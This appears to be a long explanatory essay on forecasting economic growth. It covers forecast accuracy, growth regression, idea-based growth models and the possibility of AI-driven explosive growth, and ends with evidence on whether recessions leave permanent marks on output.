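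| Period forecast | Actual growth | CBO | Last five years' average | Always 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 1996–2000 | 4.1% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 2001–2005 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Average miss, 11 forecasts | – | 0.8 points | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

CBO's forecasts were more accurate than a rule that extends recent growth, but less accurate than a rule that always predicts 3%. This result is fragile because the 11 periods overlap, one boom dominates them, and the calculation uses revised data that nobody had at the time. The 3% rule would also have done badly soon afterwards, because American growth averaged less than 2% a year from 2005 to 2022. A fixed rule does well as long as growth stays near the average it is based on, and nobody could have known in 2000 that growth was about to fall below 3%.

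CBO estimated in 2006 that growth 0.1 percentage points a year slower than projected would add $38 billion to deficits over five years. In proportion, an error of 0.8 points would add roughly $300 billion.

There is much less evidence about horizons beyond five years. CBO does not compare its longer forecasts with anyone else's. Its forecasts covered only six years before 1992, and the Blue Chip consensus covers only seven. *How often do economic forecasters get it right?* (Morikawa, 2020) found few studies of ten-year forecasts and added one. It examined ten-year growth forecasts that academic economists in Japan gave in a mid-2000s survey, which turned out too high. The decade included a global financial crisis and the 2011 earthquake, but earlier studies of government forecasts had also found more optimism at longer horizons.

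CBO currently forecasts that real GDP will grow 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. CBO (2026) also estimates a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP growth, which includes inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. At the top of that range, the economy in 2036 would be about a third larger in dollar terms than at the bottom.

### Fast growth usually fades

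American growth has varied less than growth elsewhere. Forecasters of poorer countries have had to judge how long growth of 7% or 8% a year can last, and the record suggests that it seldom lasts long. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that the most prominent feature of growth across countries is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The mean is about 2% per person a year.

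Pritchett and Summers identified 28 episodes since 1950 in which a country's output per person grew faster than 6% a year for at least eight years. The median episode lasted nine years. Growth then fell, often suddenly, to a median of 2.1%, almost exactly the world average. Long runs like those of South Korea, Taiwan and China were rare, so forecasters who projected those countries' growth decades ahead were relying on exceptions.

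A forecaster can put this into a formula. Let *k* be the share of a country's lead over the world average that carries over into the next decade:

*forecast = 2% + k × (recent growth − 2%)*

If *k* is 1, the forecast for a country growing at 8% stays at 8%, and if *k* is 0, it falls immediately to 2%. If *k* is 0.3, the forecast is 3.8%. Over twenty years, a country becomes 4.7 times as rich if it grows at 8% and 2.1 times as rich if it grows at 3.8%.

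China's growth has slowed since 2014 to about 5%, well below the rates that optimists had extrapolated, but it has not fallen to 2%. Pritchett and Summers had said that a sharp slowdown was likely, not inevitable, so one case cannot settle whether they were right. It does suggest that forecasters should expect growth to move towards 2% without assuming that it will get there within a decade.

Most of these episodes involved poorer countries copying methods that richer ones already used, and such growth slows as there is less left to copy. These slowdowns are therefore indirect evidence about what a new technology could do in the richest countries, but they do show how rarely growth above 6% has lasted, even in favourable conditions.

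### How wide should a range for the next century be?

Some decisions need forecasts for much longer than a decade. Climate policy depends on how rich the world will be in 2100, because richer economies tend to emit more and can afford more protection. In a 2018 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus estimated the uncertainty in long-run growth in two ways. They asked growth experts for probabilities, not just a best guess, and they used a statistical method that discards the year-to-year swings in past growth and keeps only the slow ones. A century of data contains only about five twenty-year stretches, so the method has few observations and produces wide ranges.

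Their main estimate was that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, that means about a two-thirds chance of growth between 1.0% and 3.2%. The average person in 2100 would be 2.4 times as rich as in 2010 at the bottom of that range and 17 times as rich at the top. Earlier forecasts had implied much less uncertainty.

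Ordinary yearly ups and downs cannot explain a range that wide. If growth varied by 2 points from year to year around a fixed average, good and bad years would offset each other, and the 90-year average would have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points (2 divided by the square root of 90). Nearly all the uncertainty must therefore be about the underlying average. The drifting-trend model that Edge and colleagues used for American productivity gives a similar figure. With yearly swings of 1.5 points and their gain of 0.115, it implies a standard deviation of 0.8 points for average growth over ten years, 0.9 over fifty and 1.1 over ninety. Most of the uncertainty over a decade comes from the yearly swings and from not knowing today's trend, while over a century most of it comes from the drift of the trend.

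A 2022 model by Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson covers output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In the model, the countries share a long-run path, and each closes its gap with that path at its own speed. Some close it so slowly that a century of data isn't enough to tell whether they are catching up at all. Because the countries share a path, evidence about one improves the estimates for the others, and the model's forecast ranges are narrower than those from studying each country alone. Even so, Müller, Stock and Watson describe the uncertainty about growth over the next hundred years as very wide.

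Researchers can check such ranges against past outcomes, at least over shorter spans. An 80% range is well calibrated if it contains the outcome about 80% of the time, however wide it is. Lunsford and West tested six statistical models on long annual records for ten economic variables in many countries. For variables that tend to return to an average, two methods were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, one of them a simple rule in which each year's value depends on the previous year's. For variables that wander without returning, a random walk, which forecasts no change from the latest value, worked best. Nobody can test a hundred-year range this way, because the data contain hardly any separate hundred-year periods.

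### The steady 2%

However, American output per person has grown by close to 2% a year since about 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the spread of electricity, cars and computers. The economist Charles Jones showed in 1995 that a line of constant growth fitted to the figures for 1880 to 1929, then extended by 58 years, misses output per person in 1987 by only about 5%.

The same line would have been badly wrong in 1933, at the bottom of the Depression. It worked by 1987 because the American economy eventually returned to its earlier trend. The line is also consistent with the changes in the productivity trend, because the faster and slower periods largely offset one another. Output per hour grew about 1.5% a year for more than twenty years and more than 3% a year for nearly ten.

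The record justifies using growth of about 2% a year as a starting point for forecasting American output per person over several decades, and requiring strong evidence before departing from it. Growth did not settle at a visibly higher rate after earlier general-purpose technologies arrived, which is a reason to doubt that a new technology will raise growth permanently just because it is important. Those earlier technologies may still have had large effects, since growth might have fallen without them.

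The US growth record doesn't justify a confident forecast for the next ten years. AI could add a percentage point to annual growth for a decade and barely change the long-run average. The record also covers only one country, which economists study closely partly because it remained a leading economy. Japan's output per person grew several times faster than America's in the 1960s but only about 1% a year after 1990, so a forecast based on its fast decades would have greatly overestimated its later growth.

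Growth of 2% has not always been normal. For most of history, output per person barely grew. An economist in 1750 who extrapolated from the previous five centuries would have predicted almost no growth and missed the change that began the steady record. Whether another such change is possible depends on what has kept growth near 2%, which we can't learn from the record alone. If growth has held steady only because the number of researchers kept rising, it could slow when that number stops rising, or speed up if machines begin to do the research.

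## What happens when growth feeds on itself, and how might AI change that feedback?

Economists call ideas "nonrival" because any number of people can use the same one at once, and Paul Romer built his 1990 growth model on this property. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can double its output with the ideas it already has, so if it doubles its ideas as well, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

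In a perfectly competitive market, the price of a product falls to the cost of making one more copy, which leaves nothing to cover the research behind it. In Romer's model, inventors receive patents that let them charge more, and firms hire researchers as long as the expected profit covers their wages. The pace of technical progress then depends on choices people make, and progress feeds on itself because each generation of researchers starts with what earlier ones found.

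### The idea equation

Most models in this family share one equation, in which *A* is the stock of ideas, measured so that 1% more ideas makes the economy 1% more productive, and *R* is the number of researchers.

*new ideas per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ*

The constant θ sets the general pace of discovery. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries help, as calculus helped physicists, and negative if researchers have used up the easy discoveries and the remaining ones take more work. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) find that a negative enough φ can make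 innovation come in waves.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

*growth rate of ideas = θ × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)*

If the number of researchers stays constant and φ is below 1, the stock of ideas keeps rising but its growth rate falls, even when old ideas help researchers find new ones. With φ at 0.5, each doubling of the stock cuts the growth rate by 29%.

If φ equals 1, *A* drops out of the equation. A constant research staff then produces a constant growth rate, and a larger staff produces permanently faster growth. This is Romer's case, and it makes research policy very powerful, because a subsidy that moved people into research would have a growth effect, not just a level effect.

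If φ is above 1, each discovery makes the next so much easier that growth accelerates even without extra researchers, and the stock of ideas becomes infinite at a finite date. This can't happen in a real economy, so such a model must stop being a good description some time before that date.

Steady growth with a fixed research staff thus requires φ to be exactly 1. Growth eventually fades if φ is 0.99 and explodes if it is 1.01. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models need some such exact value to produce constant growth.

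### Why Jones changed the model

Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that Romer's version did not fit the data. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in the late 1980s. With λ and φ both equal to 1, growth should have risen about fivefold, but it did not rise at all. Jones kept the equation but let φ be less than 1 and assumed that the number of researchers grows.

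The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. For growth to stay constant, the product R^λ × A^(φ − 1) must stay constant too. If researchers increase at rate *n* and ideas at rate *g*, the first factor grows at λ*n* and the second shrinks at (1 − φ)*g*. The two cancel when

*g = λn / (1 − φ)*

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because ideas come from research but their long-run growth rate depends on how fast the research workforce grows. The table sets λ at 1.

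| φ | Long-run growth if researchers increase 1% a year | If they increase 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% |

Raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles long-run growth, but nobody can measure φ nearly that precisely. Growth also takes decades to approach its long-run rate. Near the steady path, the gap between the two closes at a rate of about λn a year. If the number of researchers grows 1% a year and λ is 1, half the gap remains after about 70 years. Twenty years of growth data therefore mostly show the transition.

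In Jones's version, hiring more researchers once and for all has only a level effect, and its size depends on the returns to research:

*r = λ / (1 − φ)*

In semi-endogenous models, permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by 2^*r*. When the number of researchers stops increasing, growth fades towards zero. Davidson gives a probability of about 75% that these models explain steady growth in rich countries since 1900. Population growth is slowing, so Davidson considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century. The report defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year.

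### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb directly measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort that went into it. For the United States as a whole, it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

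Their main estimate for the whole economy puts 1 − φ at 3.1 when λ is 1, so φ is about −2.1 and *r* is about 0.32. With that *r*, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by about a quarter.

This is strong evidence against Romer's assumption, although it does not prove that φ is low. In Pietro Peretto's 2020 model, a larger economy has more firms, and each extra firm spreads the research budget more thinly. Total research effort can then rise for decades without raising growth, even though each firm's research remains as productive as before. Davidson doubts this account because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and because a ban on new firms would make output infinite in the model. But the model shows how market forces could hold an economy on what looks like a knife-edge.

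### Inventions that arrive at random

The idea equation produces a smooth flow of ideas. In the model that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992, research only creates a chance of an invention. Each invention raises productivity by a fixed percentage and lets its inventor take the market from the previous one. More research makes the next invention likely to come sooner, but nobody knows when.

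Suppose that each invention raises productivity by 10% and that inventions arrive once every five years on average. Average growth is then 1.9% a year. But in any decade there is a 14% chance that no invention arrives and productivity does not grow. There is also a 14% chance that four or more arrive, which would mean growth of at least 3.9% a year. A forecaster who knew the model and its parameters exactly would still miss by 1.3 percentage points a year in a typical decade.

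Real economies contain many industries, and their luck partly averages out. With a hundred independent industries, the typical miss would fall to 0.13 points. General-purpose technologies are the exception, because one invention affects most industries at once. The effects of luck also last, because each invention builds on the level already reached, so an economy keeps the gain from a good decade.

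### When machines do the research

For most of history, growth fed on itself through population. Better ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people found more ideas. According to Davidson, world output growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. A simple curve that David Roodman fitted to data going back to 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047, though the early figures are rough reconstructions. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to more researchers. Growth in those countries has been roughly constant since 1900.

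AI could close the loop again, because an economy can build computers much faster than it can raise and train scientists. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked through this possibility in 2019. In the simplest version, AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. For example, a program that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Putting a multiple of *A* in place of *R* gives

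*growth rate of ideas = constant × A^(λ + φ − 1)*

Growth now depends on the sum λ + φ in the way it previously depended on φ alone. It slows down if the sum is below 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and explodes if it exceeds 1. Growth explodes, equivalently, when the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1. If λ is 1, any positive φ makes growth explode, whereas with human researchers φ itself had to exceed 1.

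Suppose the stock of ideas is growing at 20% a year when AI takes over the research. The table shows that stock as a multiple of its starting value, with continuous compounding.

| Years since the start | λ + φ = 0.9 | λ + φ = 1.0 | λ + φ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 29 | 55 | 165 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

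The three economies eventually diverge widely, but for years their data are almost identical. After two years the stocks differ by about 1%. After five years, annual growth is 18%, 20% and 22%, a spread that ordinary measurement error could hide. To tell which economy they are in, forecasters would have to wait a decade or more, or find a way to measure λ and φ directly.

The number of years until the explosion is one divided by the product of (λ + φ − 1) and the starting growth rate, which is 50 here. If λ + φ were 1.5, it would be ten. A small error in either number changes the date a lot.

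If AI does only a share *a* of the research, and extra AI work can make up for scarce human work, the condition becomes *a*λ + φ > 1. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, AI would need to do more than half of the research. If AI work cannot make up for scarce human work, the condition is much harder to meet.

### How large are the returns to research?

Estimates for the economy as a whole are far below the threshold. Bloom and his co-authors' work implies that *r* is about 0.32, and Korinek and colleagues use 0.35 after adjusting the same estimate to their own definitions. With returns this low, handing all research to AI would produce a burst of progress that then faded.

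The calculation changes if machines also take over production. Suppose output is *A* × *K*^α, where *K* stands for everything the economy can build more of, including machines and AI workers, and α is the percentage by which output rises when *K* rises by 1%. Doubling output then doubles both *K* and the research budget. The extra *K* raises output by α doublings, and the extra research eventually adds *r* more. Growth explodes if α + *r* exceeds 1. Today α is about 0.4 and *r* is about 0.32, so the sum is roughly 0.72 and the economy is stable. If AI did enough work to raise α above 0.68, growth would explode even if ideas were as hard to find as Bloom and his co-authors estimate. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu derived this threshold in 2023.

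The argument fits Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models in which AI can do essentially all work. They conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone may not. FAI objects that a return of 0.32, estimated when the number of researchers was rising a few per cent a year, would probably fall towards zero if AI multiplied researchers without limit. No country has increased its research workforce that fast, so nobody has data that could settle this.

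Returns may be higher in AI research itself. In a 2025 model of progress in AI software, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Progress would slow soon after AI took over the research if *r* were 0.4, and would accelerate sharply if it were 3.6. The range is so wide partly because AI companies increased their staff and their computing power at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from each.

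Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance at about 50% for AI writing better AI software, 65% for AI designing better chips, and 80% for AI running factories that make more chips. These figures are judgements, and they assume that AI has already automated the work in question.

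The loops can also reinforce each other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that each make the others more productive, and add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. To take invented numbers, suppose that doubling both software and chip quality leads to 0.7 more doublings of software through software's own loop, and another 0.4 because better chips can run more AI researchers. Suppose also that the same holds for chips. Either loop alone would fade, because each doubling would lead to only 0.7 of another. Together they produce 1.1 doublings for every doubling, and growth explodes.

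Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They call the simulation simple, and the six-year figure depends on the combined strength of feedback loops that economists can estimate only roughly.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Much of the disagreement about these results is over bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so that the scarcest one limits the rest. How tightly it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks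 that account for a share *s* of GDP, then

*GDP after ÷ GDP before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))*

Software is about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by about 2%. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would raise GDP by about 1%. They also consider automating cognitive work, which makes up a third of GDP in their example. That would raise GDP by 14% if σ is 0.25, 50% if σ is 0.5 and 238% if σ is 0.75.

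The value of σ therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is indirect. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily machines replace workers, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because the studies also pick up tasks that move from people to machines. They also point out that the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has become far cheaper and more plentiful. That is what one would expect if other limits quickly restrict the gains from cheap computing.

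The formula also holds the rest of the economy fixed, so it leaves out whatever the displaced workers would produce elsewhere. This omission is large for research. Suppose AI becomes infinitely fast at 80% of research work and σ is 0.3. If the people who used to do that work do nothing else, effective research input doubles. If they all move to the remaining 20%, it rises tenfold. In that case, with λ at 1, ideas would at first grow ten times as fast, then more slowly as research got harder. The bottleneck therefore rules out an explosion but allows a large temporary acceleration.

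Jones and Tonetti also simulate the full feedback loop, in which AI gradually takes over tasks in production and research, and faster automation produces more ideas, which bring more automation. When they set the model to match past automation across American business, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, though not until about 2060. In both cases the acceleration is slow because the tasks people still do limit growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

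These dates depend on a shaky measure of the share of tasks that machines do. No statistical agency records that share, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate it for each decade and industry. By those estimates, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When Jones and Tonetti halved the estimated pace of automation, that minimum fell to 0.1 points.

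Critics mostly dispute the assumptions about how quickly the bottlenecks will disappear. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to the importance economists give to weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest case that Jones considers, because it assumes automation will come sooner. If σ is well below 1, the critics' case requires AI to take over nearly every task, including physical ones, within about fifteen years. If σ is 0.3, a machine that could do 95% of tasks infinitely well would multiply output by only 3.6, and growth would then depend on how fast people improve at the remaining 5%.

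### More researchers or better ones?

The simple model assumes that enough weak AI researchers can replace one strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) questions this assumption, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Better efficiency is like having more researchers, but it doesn't help with tasks that AI cannot yet do, so rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is weak evidence that an intelligence explosion is near.

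AI research also needs data, and computers for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds these limits, together with a loop in which higher output pays for more computing power and data. It also separates two outcomes that people often confuse. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI speeds up its own progress without more staff or computing power from outside. In an intelligence explosion, capabilities become infinite at a finite date, and an economy could have years of acceleration without coming near that point.

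### What the feedback adds by 2030

Over the next few years, this feedback could have a tiny effect on GDP even if AI advances quickly. Korinek and colleagues, whose scenarios run to 2030, assume that the economy spends a given share of GDP on research, so when AI raises GDP, it also raises research spending. If GDP is 5% higher than it would have been, research spending is 5% higher, and the growth rate of ideas rises by at most a twentieth, from 1% a year to 1.05%.

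In their most extreme scenario, research input is about 32% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the gains take decades to build up, and the stock is only 0.6% higher by 2030. In all three of their scenarios, this channel adds well under 1% to labour productivity.

Korinek and colleagues call the result likely a lower bound because, in their model, new ideas make people more productive but do not make AI better or automate any further tasks. They include AI's improvement of itself in their assumption about how much AI saves on each task, so the model cannot produce an explosion, whatever the returns to research. Their result is good evidence that a richer economy's larger research budget will do little by 2030, but it is not evidence about how fast AI can improve AI.

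### Can AI do research yet?

AI companies report that their own systems already speed up their research. Over the past year, many tests have found that AI agents can make progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, argues that such tests are too narrow and describes two case studies of open-ended research. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

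Two projects are a small sample, and models keep improving. But the pattern is what we would expect from a weak-link model, with AI doing the programming while people still have to choose good questions and judge the answers. It also suggests that tracking how far AI automates each research task would be more useful than following any single test score. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty research tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. If Epoch AI repeats the ratings over several years, they will show whether, and how quickly, the list of tasks that only people can do is shrinking.

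## Do recessions and booms leave a permanent mark on output?

If firms pay for research out of their profits, a recession that cuts profits also cuts research, and the economy may still be poorer decades later as a result. In the usual account of the business cycle, a recession only pushes output below a trend that depends on population and technology, and a few years of fast growth bring it back.

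Suppose forecasters expect growth of 2% a year and a recession leaves output 4% lower than they expected. If output returns to a fixed trend, it must later grow faster than 2% until it has made up the 4%. If the shock is permanent, growth goes back to 2% and output stays 4% below its old path for good. One equation covers both cases:

*gap this year = ρ × gap last year + new shock*

The gap is the distance between output and its old path, and ρ is the share of the gap that remains from one year to the next. If ρ is 0.7, a 4% gap shrinks to 0.7% after five years and 0.1% after ten. If ρ is 1, the gap never closes. Economists then say output follows a random walk, because every shock moves the starting point for all later years.

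### Ten years ahead

Persistence makes no difference to a forecast for next year, but a great deal to a forecast for the next decade. If the typical yearly shock is *s* and the forecaster looks *h* years ahead, the standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is

*standard error = s × √(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ^(2h − 2))*

When ρ is 1, this is *s* times the square root of *h*. The table uses yearly shocks of 2%. In the middle column, half of each shock is permanent and the other half fades with ρ at 0.7.

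| Years ahead | Fixed trend (ρ = 0.7) | Half of each shock permanent | Random walk (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| 30 | 2.8% | 6.2% | 11.0% |

If output returns to a fixed trend, forecast uncertainty stops growing after about five years because old shocks fade as fast as new ones arrive, whereas under a random walk it grows indefinitely.

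Published estimates of what AI will add to productivity over ten years include 0.66% and 6.8%. If hours worked stay the same, output rises by the same percentages. In an economy with a fixed trend, ordinary shocks would put output 6.8% or more above the forecast less than one time in a hundred, so a gain of that size would stand out. If output follows a random walk, shocks would have that effect about one time in seven. A gain of 0.66% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary shocks in either economy, because they would put output at least that far above the forecast more than 40% of the time.

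These calculations understate forecast errors because they treat the trend growth rate as known. The Congressional Budget Office's five-year forecasts have typically missed growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, or about 4% of output by the fifth year. That is closer to the 4.5% error implied by a random walk than to the 2.8% implied by a fixed trend. But mistakes about the trend would also widen the errors, so we can't tell from this comparison which description is right.

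### Does output return to a fixed trend?

Until the early 1980s, economists commonly drew a smooth line through the output figures and called the deviations from it the cycle. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconmic time series*, tested whether the line was there. They took fourteen annual American series, including output, employment and prices, and estimated an equation of this form for each, with the series in logarithms:

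*value this year = constant + b × year + ρ × value last year + shock*

The test is whether ρ could be 1. Ordinary statistical tables give the wrong answer here because estimates of ρ come out too low when the true value is 1, averaging about 0.9 in a century of data. Using tables that correct for this, Nelson and Plosser could rule out a random walk for only one series, the unemployment rate.

The test was too weak to support the conclusion many economists drew from it, that most shocks to output are permanent. With sixty years of data, it would usually fail to reject a random walk even for an economy that closed a fifth of its gap from trend every year. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, re-examined the same series and found that the tests cannot distinguish between the rival models, even though the models imply very different persistence. DeJong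 and Whiteman, in *Reconsidering 'trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series'*, found that for many of the series, someone would infer a random walk from the data only if they already thought a fixed trend very improbable.

A test for ρ = 1 also doesn't measure how large the permanent component of output is. That component can be so small that a shock today barely changes the forecast for twenty years' time. John Campbell and Gregory Mankiw made this point in *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?* and measured the component's size instead. Using American data since the Second World War, they found that an unexpected 1% rise in output should raise the long-run forecast by more than 1%.

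Cochrane (1988), in *How Big Is the Random Walk in GNP?*, measured the same thing differently and got nearly the opposite answer. (GNP, gross national product, was the headline American measure before GDP.) His statistic compares growth over long and short spans:

*variance ratio = variance of growth over k years ÷ (k × variance of growth over one year)*

The variance ratio is the variance of output growth over *k* years divided by *k* times the variance over one year. In a random walk, yearly shocks add up without cancelling, so the ratio is 1. If output returns to a fixed trend, good and bad years offset each other and the ratio falls as *k* rises. When 70% of a deviation from trend remains after a year (ρ = 0.7), the ratio is 0.32 over ten years and 0.11 over thirty. Cochrane found that the ratio for US output fell well below 1, so much of a typical shock had faded within a couple of decades.

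The two results differ because Campbell and Mankiw fitted models with only a few terms. Such models forecast the next quarter well, but if output makes up its losses over ten or twenty years, the recovery in any one quarter is too small for such a model to detect. *Multivariate Estimates of the Permanent Components of GNP and Stock Prices* (Cochrane and Sbordone, 1988) added data on consumer spending. If spending keeps roughly the same ratio to income over the long run, both must share the same permanent component, so spending data help to show how much of a change in output will last.

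Cochrane's result depends heavily on the country and period. Cogley (1990), in *International Evidence on the Size of the Random Walk in Output*, calculated the ratio for nine rich countries from 1871 to 1985 and found such stable long-run growth only in the United States. J. Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers, in *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP*, could reject a random walk for American output over a whole century but found strong persistence after 1945. The full recovery from the Great Depression probably accounts for much of the apparent return to trend over the century, and the United States has had no comparable slump since 1945.

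In *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, Lawrence Christiano and Martin Eichenbaum argued that forty years of data cannot settle whether shocks to output are permanent. The rival models differ only in how a shock today changes the forecast for the infinitely distant future, and the data contain almost no evidence about that. Economists have learned more by studying how a recession can lower output years later.

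### How a recession can slow technology

In idea-based growth models, a recession can leave a permanent mark on output. When sales fall, a new product promises less profit, so firms spend less on research. They also spend less on adoption, which means putting existing technologies to use by, for example, buying equipment, retraining staff and reorganising production. When demand recovers, both kinds of spending return to normal, but firms don't automatically make up for the research and adoption they skipped.

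The damage from lost research alone is small. Suppose research raises productivity by 1% a year and a recession cuts research effort by a fifth for two years. If the number of new ideas is proportional to effort, productivity ends up about 0.4% lower than it would have been. In a semi-endogenous model the gap eventually closes, but so slowly that a forecaster looking ten years ahead can treat it as permanent.

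Slower adoption can reduce productivity more. If firms normally take five years to start using a new technology and a slump stretches that to seven, productivity falls two years behind its old path, a loss of about 2%. Firms can recover this loss, however, because the unused technologies still exist.

A recession can therefore do lasting damage that is not strictly permanent. This can happen even when the recession has no effect on technology. In the model in *Capital Demand Driven Business Cycles* (Naumann-Woleske, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2021), technology improves at a fixed pace that the economy does not affect, and swings in investment push output far from its growth path. The deviations vanish in the long run, but the swings most often last 40 to 70 years.

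### Cycles that last for decades

Diego Comin and Mark Gertler worked out in detail how booms and recessions can affect output through technology in *Medium Term Business Cycles* (2003, published in final form in 2006). Economists usually count only swings lasting up to eight years (32 quarters) as part of the business cycle and treat slower movements as part of the trend. Comin and Gertler included swings of up to fifty years (200 quarters) in the cycle and applied this definition to American data from 1948 to 2001.

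Measured this way, the business cycle was much larger and more persistent. Output per person of working age typically deviated from trend by 4.12%, compared with 2.39% by the usual definition. When output was one point above trend in one year, it was on average 0.65 points above trend the next, compared with 0.16 points by the usual definition. By this measure, output rose about 14% relative to trend during the 1960s and fell by about as much during the productivity slowdown that followed.

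Comin and Gertler built a model in which firms pay for both research and adoption, and adopting a new technology takes ten years on average. The only shock in the simulations was a change in the cost of labour, unrelated to technology, which stood in for the frictions that cause ordinary recessions. After a bad shock, output recovered for about a decade and then levelled off, and about half of the initial fall was never made up. When they removed research and adoption from the model, output returned to where it had started.

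The model reproduced the size of the swings in output, hours and TFP quite closely. It did worse on research spending, which varied almost twice as much as in the data, and on the price of capital goods, which varied only about 60% as much. Comin and Gertler call the exercise a first pass, not a formal test. They also tried a more conventional model in which technology shocks come from outside. Those shocks alone generated about 80% of the variation in output, but only about half of the variation in hours relative to output.

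The evidence for such long cycles is also thin because fifty-three years of data can contain only one fifty-year cycle. Comin and Gertler note that data up to 1973 would have shown no difference between their cycle and the ordinary one. The same data can also be described as a change in trend in the early 1970s.

### The slump after 2008

The slow recovery from the 2007–09 recession was a harder test of the theory. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, first checked whether adoption slows in bad times. For 26 technologies that spread between 1947 and 2003, from tufted carpets to CT scanners, 21 in Britain and five in the United States, they measured how fast the ratio of firms using the technology to firms not using it grew. When output was 1% below trend, that ratio grew about 3.7 percentage points a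 year more slowly. During the 2008–09 downturn, the spread of broadband and online trading among British firms slowed by about three-quarters.

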